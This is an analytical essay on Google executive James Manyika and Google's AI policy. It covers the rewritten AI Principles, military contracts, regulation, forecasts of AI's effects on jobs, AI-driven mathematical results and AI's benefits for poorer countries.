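Google is also more definite than Manyika. Its researchers have published safety work that assumes highly capable AI could arrive by 2030. Its Frontier Safety Framework sets "Critical Capability Levels", thresholds at which a model could do severe harm without precautions. They cover cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, among other dangers. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how the company tested its Gemini 3 model against these levels, gave Britain's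 AI Security Institute early access and obtained assessments from independent evaluators such as Apollo Research. A forum at Google DeepMind then approves or refuses each model's release. This is close to a stopping condition, but Google sets the thresholds, judges whether a model has reached them and decides whether its precautions are good enough.

### Bold and responsible

Google sums up its approach to AI as "bold and responsible". The phrase first appeared in a company blog post in January 2023, after months of discussion among Manyika, Pichai, Hassabis and a few other executives. It soon turned up in executives' interviews and in Google's quarterly financial reports.

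At Google's developer conference that May, Manyika conceded that there was "a natural tension" between "bold" and "responsible", and said the company should embrace it. He argued that a company can stay bold for long only if it is "responsible from the start". His reasoning seems to be that a company that harms its users loses public trust, and with it the freedom to try ambitious things. The January document called that trust critical if AI is to deliver on its potential. Manyika also told De Vynck that being bold "doesn't mean hurry up", but doing useful things that benefit everybody.

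The argument is sound for a company that can wait, but Google was under heavy pressure in early 2023, when it rushed to launch its chatbot, Bard, to catch up with OpenAI's ChatGPT. Tamara Kneese, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, told De Vynck that Bard was already causing harm. She complained that big technology companies call for regulation while "quickly shipping products with little to no oversight". A Washington Post investigation had found that several chatbots, including Bard, gave dangerous weight-loss advice, such as very low-calorie diets and even tapeworms.

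Manyika answered that Google had launched Bard with an older model that had undergone more training and adjustment, instead of a more powerful but unproven one. This is evidence of restraint, because holding back the stronger model put Bard at a disadvantage when users were comparing it with ChatGPT. But Kneese had complained about oversight, and choosing the safer of two models doesn't show that it was ready. Months after the launch, Bard still often made things up, and Google still called it an experiment.

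Rebecca Johnson, an AI ethics researcher at the University of Sydney who had been a visiting researcher at Google, was blunter: "It just sounds like a slogan." One test is which word takes priority when they conflict, and the January document supports both answers. Its signatories said that Google's AI Principles put safety and the avoidance of harm above business considerations, but also that its work on responsible AI should "help shape but don't slow down innovation" that can benefit people. If responsibility may never slow anything down, it can contribute little in the cases where Manyika says the tension is real.

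By 2026 Johnson's criticism had lost some of its force, because Google had backed the phrase with many procedures. In 2025 one team completed more than 350 exercises in which people attacked Google's own systems to find weaknesses. When Gemini acts as an agent in the Chrome browser, a separate model can veto its actions, and the user must confirm any payment. These precautions set a standard for judging Google's work for other customers.

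### The rewritten AI Principles

Google published its AI Principles in 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. The company did not renew its Maven contract, and Pichai promised that Google would not design or deploy AI for weapons meant to hurt people, or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" (AFP, *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, 2025).

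On 4 February 2025 Google removed those promises. Manyika and Hassabis explained the new version in a post they both signed, Google's *Responsible AI*. The table compares the four removed commitments, as listed by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, with the nearest wording in the post.

| Commitment of 2018: no AI for... | Nearest wording in the 2025 post |
|---|---|
| Weapons | None; companies and governments should create AI that "supports national security" |
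| Surveillance that violates accepted norms | None specific to surveillance |
| Technologies likely to cause overall harm | Google will assess whether benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks" |
| Purposes contrary to international law and human rights | Google's work will "stay consistent with" widely accepted principles of both |

Google replaced the list with three tenets: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Parts of the old text survive in a softer form, as the last two rows of the table show. The loss of the weapons and surveillance promises matters more, because they named things Google would not do, and employees and outsiders could check whether the company had kept them. Google uses its own judgement to weigh benefits against risks, and outsiders rarely see its reasoning.

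Manyika and Hassabis gave several reasons for the change. Since 2018, AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology that billions of people use. The G7, the International Organization for Standardization and various democracies had published their own frameworks, so companies could look to common standards. The two men also cited a global competition for leadership in AI, and believed democracies should lead, "guided by core values like freedom, equality, and respect for human rights". They added that Google would consider whether work needed custom research or relied on general-purpose technology already widely available. This presumably makes it easier to approve selling a widely available model to an army.

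The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, replied that people whom an AI system targets or kills by mistake will take little comfort from the fact that a democracy was operating it. EFF also thought Google's motive was money. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) points out that Google dropped its voluntary limits within weeks of President Trump revoking his predecessor's order on AI safety, which had required developers to share some test results with the government.

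There is still a good case for the change. A model that translates messages and summarises reports is useful to any army, and its maker can't tell in advance which summary will contribute to an attack. A ban on weapons work is therefore much harder to apply to a general model than to a targeting program. Democracies need to defend themselves against countries that will use AI in war, and if careful companies refuse to help, less careful ones will do the work. It is also reasonable to think that elected governments rather than technology executives should decide how a country fights. Even while the old promises were in force, Google was supplying cloud and AI services to the Israeli government under a contract called Project Nimbus, which EFF and others had criticised for years.

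But this argument for working with armed forces doesn't explain why Google had to drop its surveillance promise, which ruled out only surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. A democracy that respects human rights, as Manyika and Hassabis want it to, should not need such surveillance. Dropping the promise is especially hard to reconcile with what Manyika had said about Rhodesia and facial recognition less than two years earlier.

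### Military work since 2025

Google moved quickly into military work after the rewrite. In July 2025 it and three other companies signed Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each. Biddle (2026) obtained documents through a lawsuit for *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, and they show that the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". In December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an AI platform for its staff that runs on Google's Gemini. Its daily users rose from 80,000 at launch to 1.5 million by June 2026, according to *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026).

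In April 2026 Google agreed to let the military use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". IBTimes UK's *Incredibly Ashamed* reported that the company described this as an amendment to an existing contract. On 1 May the Pentagon announced similar agreements with eight companies, including Google. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* said the agreements would help make the US military "an AI-first fighting force".

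Google's agreement says that mass surveillance within the United States and autonomous weapons without proper human supervision are not intended uses of the technology, and that it "should not be used" for them. Legal experts told Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, said that Google has to remove Gemini's safeguards if they prevent the government from doing something lawful. He thought OpenAI's contract gave firmer protection against some kinds of surveillance, though OpenAI had published only part of it. Google's Chrome agent has to ask its user before it buys anything, but Google cannot insist on a comparable check under this contract.

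Much therefore depends on the word "lawful". Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, pointed out in a letter to the defence secretary that US law doesn't forbid the military to use lethal autonomous weapons. Legal experts told Nolan that agencies are allowed to buy personal data from brokers and have AI analyse it, which could amount to mass surveillance of Americans. This weakens the argument that elected governments should set the limits, because the United States has set few on these two questions. Warren asked for the full text of all eight contracts and complained that the Pentagon had given Congress no meaningful information about their safeguards.

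A DeepMind researcher who opposed the deal admitted to Nolan that models like Gemini are too large and slow to run on a drone. The researcher worried more about the precedent, because companies that hand over general models with few conditions now will find it hard to tighten the terms once the models are more capable.

Google's defenders can point to what happened to Anthropic, which refused the "any lawful purpose" terms. The Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products. Anthropic went to court, and the Pentagon signed with Anthropic's competitors. The refusal hurt the company and did not keep AI out of classified military work. Manyika described this problem with competition in 2022.

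Staff tried to change Google's mind, as they had over Maven. About 600 of them, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents, signed a letter urging the company to reject all classified work. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist, wrote 25 pages of alternative contract terms and oversight arrangements and sent them to Hassabis. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner says Hassabis referred him to two policy staff, who did nothing with the proposal before Google signed. He also reports that Hassabis insisted the AI Principles "haven't changed". They may not have changed since the 2025 version, but they have changed since the 2018 one.

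In May, DeepMind workers in Britain voted to unionise over the military contracts (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). Resignations followed, including that of Sofia Liguori, an engineer who had joined DeepMind to work on routing power through electrical grids and left in October. In her farewell letter, she wrote of "a fantasy world" where AI helps to decarbonise grids and protect ecosystems (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). She no longer believed the technology would do more good than harm, whereas Manyika had answered that question with a conditional yes.

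Another researcher, Andreas Kirsch, resigned the same month. He told the BBC that Google seems to know little about what the Pentagon does with its AI and seems unable to veto it. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of the BBC's report, also relays Google's response that it reviews all public-sector contracts through a consistent process, which includes checking them against its AI Principles. But those principles have contained no promise about weapons since 2025.

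These accounts do not describe Manyika as a negotiator of the deal, and it would be unfair to treat the contract as his personal view. He is, however, responsible for the February 2025 post he signed, which gave the reasons for removing the promise that stood in the way of the deal.

### Rules that would delay a product

"AI is too important not to regulate," Manyika told The National (2025) at Davos. "It's also too important not to regulate well." The newspaper published his remarks six days before Google rewrote its principles. He repeated the first point in the Bloomberg interview, where he described oversight as a responsibility that industry, government and society share.

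Manyika's position depends on what he means by regulating AI "well". The January 2023 document called for regulation that encourages innovation and beneficial uses while avoiding misuse and harm. Both supporters and opponents of almost any AI bill could agree with that. The harder question is whether Manyika would accept a binding rule that kept a Google product off the market until the company had convinced an outside party that it was safe.

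Google has been clearer than Manyika about particular laws. In March 2025 it asked the Trump administration to support federal pre-emption of state laws on the most advanced models, meaning that a national law would override them. There is a respectable argument for this, since complying with fifty sets of rules is wasteful and a strong national standard could protect people better. But if pre-emption comes before such a standard exists, its immediate effect is fewer rules. That July, Google agreed to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. But Kent Walker, the company's president of global affairs, said at the same time that the Act and the code risked slowing the development and use of AI in Europe. His specific worries included steps that slow approvals.

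Manyika has good reasons to be wary of such provisions. His argument about missed use applies to any approval process, because people who would benefit from a tool go without it while officials deliberate. Officials also usually know less about a new model than its developers do. Long approvals can protect large companies from small ones that can't afford the lawyers, which would make such approvals bad policy even where they suited Google.

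Yet his own statements favour binding rules more than the company's do. As co-chair of the UN advisory body, he told reporters that companies' voluntary commitments were "not enough", and a year later Google supported his point by withdrawing one of its own. If capability must not outrun risk management, somebody has to be able to hold a product back when it does, and a developer competing with rivals is badly placed to do that alone.

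The Pentagon contracts suggest that Google might even gain from stricter law. If Congress had banned mass surveillance with AI and required human control of autonomous weapons, every supplier would have worked under the same limits, and none would have had to choose between its conditions and its contract, as Anthropic did. Manyika's support for regulation would be much more informative if he named a rule that he would have backed even though it would have delayed a Google product. He did not name one in the October 2026 interview, as Kanchwala reports it.

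## His case for the benefits: jobs, science and poorer countries

Manyika supports AI because of the benefits he expects from it, and he was studying its effects on work well before he joined Google. In January 2017 he and colleagues at the McKinsey Global Institute published *A Future That Works*. They broke about 800 occupations down into some 2,000 activities, such as greeting customers, and scored each activity against 18 capabilities, from fine motor skill to understanding language. They counted an activity as automatable if already demonstrated technology could reach the level it required. By that measure, automatable activities took up about half of all paid working time worldwide, but fewer than 5% of occupations consisted entirely of them.

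Those figures describe what was technically possible, not what would happen. The institute's *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained*, published that December, set out scenarios for 2030. In the middle scenario, automation displaces about 400 million workers worldwide, but rising demand creates enough new work to offset the loss.

### Tasks and whole jobs

Manyika thinks this picture still holds. He told Platformer in 2026 that some jobs will shrink, some will grow, and many more will change, as the bank teller's did after 1970. The interviewer recalled McKinsey's figures as 50% of tasks and 10% of occupations. Manyika did not dispute the second figure but answered with a looser measure, saying that under 10% of occupations have about 90% of their tasks automatable. He said labour economists mostly argue over whether that share will be nearer 2% or 10% in the next decade.

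Estimates of how many jobs could be automated depend heavily on the cut-off used. In a 2025 update, published after Manyika had left, McKinsey found that existing technology could in theory automate 57% of US working hours and put about 40% of jobs in highly automatable categories, according to Robotics and Automation News (2025). McKinsey said this was not a forecast of job losses.

Manyika uses the idea of weak links to explain the gap between tasks and jobs. Many tasks in a job depend on one another, so the slowest one limits the pace of the work. Suppose a report takes an analyst ten hours, and AI can do eight hours of that work instantly. The analyst still has to do the other two hours, and so can write at most five reports in the time one used to take. In general, if AI automates a share *p* of the work, output per worker can rise by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *p*), which is ten at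 90% and a hundred at 99%.

This explains well why employers will still need people, but not how many. If customers want only twice as many reports, the firm needs only 40% of its analysts, and the rest lose their jobs even though nobody has automated the whole job. Manyika knows that the outcome depends on demand. He expects the world to want far more software than it has, and he accepts that demand is limited in other fields. His figure of under 10% of occupations, which he uses against the more alarming forecasts, therefore doesn't limit how many jobs could be lost.

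In *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025), Manyika and David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, use the distinction between tasks and jobs to advise designers. Some tools, such as dishwashers, replace expertise, while others, such as stethoscopes, are useful only to someone who has it. They argue that a tool designed to automate a job but unable to do it also makes a bad collaborator. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot switched itself off, leaving startled pilots with little recent practice at flying by hand in control. They stalled an aircraft that was still flyable. A head-up display, which projects flight data into the pilot's line of sight, avoids this sudden handover because the pilot flies the plane throughout.

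Their medical evidence is more mixed. MIT researchers gave radiologists an AI tool that outperformed two-thirds of them, but on average the radiologists' diagnoses did not improve. The radiologists often overruled the tool when it was confident and deferred to it when it was unsure. Autor and Manyika blame the tool's design, and offer Google's AMIE, a system for medical conversations, as a better-designed tool. They write that a doctor working with AMIE outscored a doctor working alone on 30 of 32 measures. But the *Nature* paper they link to, by Tu and colleagues (2025), tested AMIE by itself against doctors, in text chats with actors playing patients. AMIE alone outscored the doctors on 30 of 32 measures, which is evidence for automating at least this kind of consultation.

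The essay's advice can still be right where AI is unreliable. Its forecast that AI probably won't be ready to automate whole expert jobs "for most of the next decade" is more open to being proved wrong. The essay also warns that if AI does the work of research assistants and surgical residents, beginners lose their chance to learn by doing it. That warning is relevant to the dispute over young workers.

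### The bet

Two leaders at rival AI companies expect much faster change. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told Axios in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. In a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he repeated his warning that AI could displace "half of all entry-level white collar jobs in the next 1–5 years". Mustafa Suleyman, head of AI at Microsoft, told the Financial Times in February 2026 that most of the tasks lawyers, accountants and others do at a computer would be "fully automated by an AI within the next 12 to 18 months".

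When the interviewer asked about Amodei and Suleyman, Manyika replied, "let's take the bet." He said some people had predicted two years earlier that half of all jobs would be gone in two years, and "two years is up." Amodei and Suleyman had made different predictions. Amodei's warning was a year old and covered only entry-level office jobs, and Suleyman was talking about tasks. The interviewer had paraphrased both of them loosely, which may explain why Manyika's reply didn't match what they had said.

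| Forecast | What it covers | When it falls due |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, May 2025 | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs; unemployment of 10–20% | Between May 2026 and May 2030 |
| Suleyman, February 2026 | Most tasks in professional computer work | February to August 2027 |
| The one Manyika bets against | Half of all jobs | Two years after it is made |
| Manyika, spring 2026 | Fewer than 10% of jobs automated away | Spring 2027 |

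Manyika could win his bet even if Amodei is right. If entry-level office jobs were a sixth of all jobs, losing half of them would remove about 8% of employment. That would be a disaster for people in their twenties, but it would still be below Manyika's 10%.

US figures for late 2026 look much closer to his picture than to mass unemployment. HRD America reported that unemployment was 4.0% in November, although hiring had stalled and payrolls fell by 6,000. Fortune reported that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, and had estimated that construction jobs linked to data centres were 319,000 above trend. However, the layoff count leaves out people whom companies never hired.

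### Young workers

The best-known evidence of that quieter effect comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. They used payroll records covering millions of American workers, sorted occupations by how much of their work AI could affect, and compared employment in the more and less exposed ones by age. Their August 2026 revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers Has Widened to 19%*, extends the data to June 2026. By then, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11% since November 2022 in the more exposed occupations and grown by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. There was no such gap among older workers and no widespread displacement in the economy as a whole.

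The gap comes mainly from less hiring rather than more departures, and it is concentrated where people use AI to replace tasks. Where they use it to assist workers, employment is flat or rising, especially among experienced staff. These findings fit Autor and Manyika's distinction well, and their worry about apprenticeships even better.

Yet Manyika doubts that AI explains the decline. He told Platformer that the sharp falls began around October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out and well before many companies had adopted it. In his view AI may account for "a tiny sliver", and interest rates and the after-effects of the pandemic for much more. Iscenko and Millet (2026) support him on timing. They found vacancies in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, so the later fall in employment could be the delayed result of a hiring freeze. Fabien Curto Millet is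 Google's chief economist, but *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) makes the same case about timing in its title.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors had already conceded part of this in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, published in February 2026. When they allowed for changes in each firm's overall hiring, the decline became noticeable only in 2024, and they accepted that other causes probably explained some of the earlier fall. But they found that the occupations most exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and hardly exposed to AI.

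Manyika's objection therefore holds up well for 2022 but poorly for the period that followed. The gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked, which a hiring freeze in 2022 doesn't easily explain. This doesn't show that AI caused the whole gap. The gap shrinks once Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for education, and it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. They describe their results as patterns, not as estimates of AI's effect.

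Studies of other countries and with other methods have similarly mixed results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites national studies of Denmark and the United States that found no clear effect on total employment, and a British study that found slower hiring, particularly of juniors, at firms more exposed to AI. "Tiny sliver" looks too confident, and economists do not appear to have measured AI's share.

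Manyika's account of the technology is already out of date. In the spring he said that AI could complete some tasks of "up to four-plus hours" with reasonable predictability. In September, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that dozens of agents wrote in 11 days under one researcher. By December, the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The ability to do longer tasks weakens the weak-link argument somewhat, because an AI that can complete a whole project hands work over to a person less often. However, code and proofs are easier to check than most work, including a nurse's or a site manager's.

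If automation eliminated 10% of jobs by spring 2027, that would count against Manyika, but hardly anyone expects it, so winning the bet would prove little. Better tests are whether the hiring gap spreads to experienced workers and whether employment falls sharply in occupations that still have many tasks only people can do. He also said demand for software developers was rising, and he is most confident about demand in that field, so a lasting fall in their numbers would weaken his case.

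Manyika said he is kept awake by the question of how to support workers through the transition, which he considers a job for companies like Google as well as employers and policymakers. By his account, the United States lost about 4 million jobs to competition from China, a small number for the whole economy but "everything" to the people and places affected. He thinks wage insurance, retraining and other support fell far short. He has reason to worry whether or not he wins the bet, because even modest job losses can ruin a town.

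### Science and mathematics

In his 2022 *Daedalus* introduction, Manyika wrote that AI had yet to meet the grand challenge of devising new concepts in science and mathematics. Four years later he edited another issue, with 33 scientists, on AI and discovery. In *Introductory Notes*, Manyika (2026) cites AlphaFold as the leading success. This Google DeepMind system predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. More than 3.3 million scientists have used its database of over 200 million predicted structures. A researcher without a laboratory can look up a structure that might once have taken years to determine.

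He also reports a drawback for science. Hao and colleagues analysed more than 40 million papers and found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as much as others and receive about five times the citations, while science as a whole covers a narrower range of questions. AI works best where data are plentiful, so researchers move toward those topics.

He was cautious about AI in mathematics. Drawing on work by Terence Tao and colleagues, he wrote that AI was good at finding complex "constructions", meaning explicit objects with a required property, but struggled with problems it could not approach by gradually improving a score. He concluded that AI "currently lacks the capacity for deep new insights" and that for now it served as an aid to human intuition.

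That judgement was out of date by the end of the year. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, the company's AI. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The next day, the proof was certified by the community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Alpöge had guided the approach until, in his words quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Three days after the release, Anthropic and OpenAI each published AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a central conjecture about the limits of algebraic computation.

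AI also did more than search for constructions. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 analysis by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months. Counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. If AI were mainly good at constructions, one would expect most of its results to be counterexamples.

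Manyika had allowed for this by writing "currently" and "for now". The challenge he set in 2022 was also about new concepts, and one can prove an old conjecture without inventing a concept that other mathematicians will build on or asking a new question. But an AI that outpaces the mathematician working with it on the Riemann hypothesis is hard to describe as only an aid to intuition.

Progress in medicine or materials will probably be slower than in mathematics. Manyika expects the bottleneck in science to move from producing ideas to checking them, and a computer can check a proof in a day while a drug needs years of trials. Mathematicians already feel the effects on their careers. About 70% of the 268 graduate students and postdocs surveyed by Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen in the previous couple of months.

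### The AI divide

Manyika told Semafor in 2024 that the existing digital divide must not become "an AI divide in a way that leaves out the Global South", and he repeated the warning at Davos in January 2026. He told Platformer that no law of economics or nature guarantees that everyone will benefit. Google's response includes offering cheaper models, and some that anyone can download, alongside its most capable ones. Manyika also wants investment in infrastructure and training. In September 2026 he said that people in the Global South are "a little bit more optimistic" about AI than those in the West (Capelouto, 2026, *Global South more optimistic about AI than the US, Google exec says*).

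Tuberculosis is one of his main examples. Business Today (2026) reported him as saying that nearly 40% of cases worldwide go undiagnosed. That was about right for 2021, when the pandemic had disrupted testing, but it is now too high. The World Health Organization's *Global Tuberculosis Report 2025* estimates that 10.7 million people fell ill in 2024 and that health services diagnosed and reported 8.3 million of them, leaving 22% undiagnosed or unreported. That is still more than 2 million people. Since 2021, the WHO has recommended software that reads chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis.

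How much the software helps depends on whether a clinic can follow up the X-ray with laboratory tests. Kazemzadeh and colleagues (2022) tested Google's system on 1,236 people from four countries. It caught 88% of active tuberculosis cases, compared with 75% for a group of Indian radiologists, and correctly cleared 79% of people without the disease, compared with the radiologists' 84%. If 1% of the people screened had tuberculosis, the system would find about nine of the ten cases in every thousand people and raise about 208 false alarms. A clinic with laboratory tests can identify these false alarms cheaply, but one without them may treat many healthy people or lose the benefit of screening.

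Manyika also told Business Today that Google had scanned the retinas of more than 600,000 patients in India for diabetic eye disease. The figure doesn't measure how many of them kept their sight. When Beede and colleagues (2020) studied Google's system in Thai clinics, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to read, often because of the lighting. Nurses then had to send patients to a specialist, a visit the scan was supposed to spare them.

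The evidence partly supports his translation example. Google added 110 languages to its translation service in 2024, about a quarter of them African. But Adegoke (2026) reports in *AI's uncertain opportunity for Africa* that African policymakers and technology leaders are seriously worried that large language models leave out the continent's languages. Someone who can translate a sentence into Wolof may still be unable to get reliable medical or farming advice in that language.

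The evidence is weakest for outbreak forecasting. Google said in 2025 that the WHO's Africa office was using Google's models to predict which areas of the Democratic Republic of Congo were at risk of cholera. The office's use of the models doesn't show that their forecasts are accurate. Google's earlier Flu Trends service at one point in the 2012–13 season predicted more than double the actual share of doctor visits for flu-like illness.

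The strongest evidence for Manyika's hopes is a randomized trial that Google DeepMind ran in Sierra Leone, described in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026). Teachers led lessons with a tutor based on Gemini for eight weeks, and mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations compared with the control group. That gain would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile, and it is more than a year of typical progress there. Google was testing its own product, but random assignment makes it hard to attribute the gain to keener schools or better students.

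AI tutors do not help everywhere. Liu and colleagues (2026) found that giving students access to one lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations across 30 instructors at a US university. In Sierra Leone, teachers directed how students used the tutor, which may explain part of the difference in results. Students there may also have had fewer other sources of help.

Stronger students gained most in the Sierra Leone trial. Manyika talks about the AI divide mainly as a matter of who has access, but the gap between these students and weaker ones grew even though they all had the same tutor in the same lessons. A government that bought such a tutor for every school could narrow its gap with richer countries but widen the gap between students in its own classrooms, unless teachers gave weaker students extra help.
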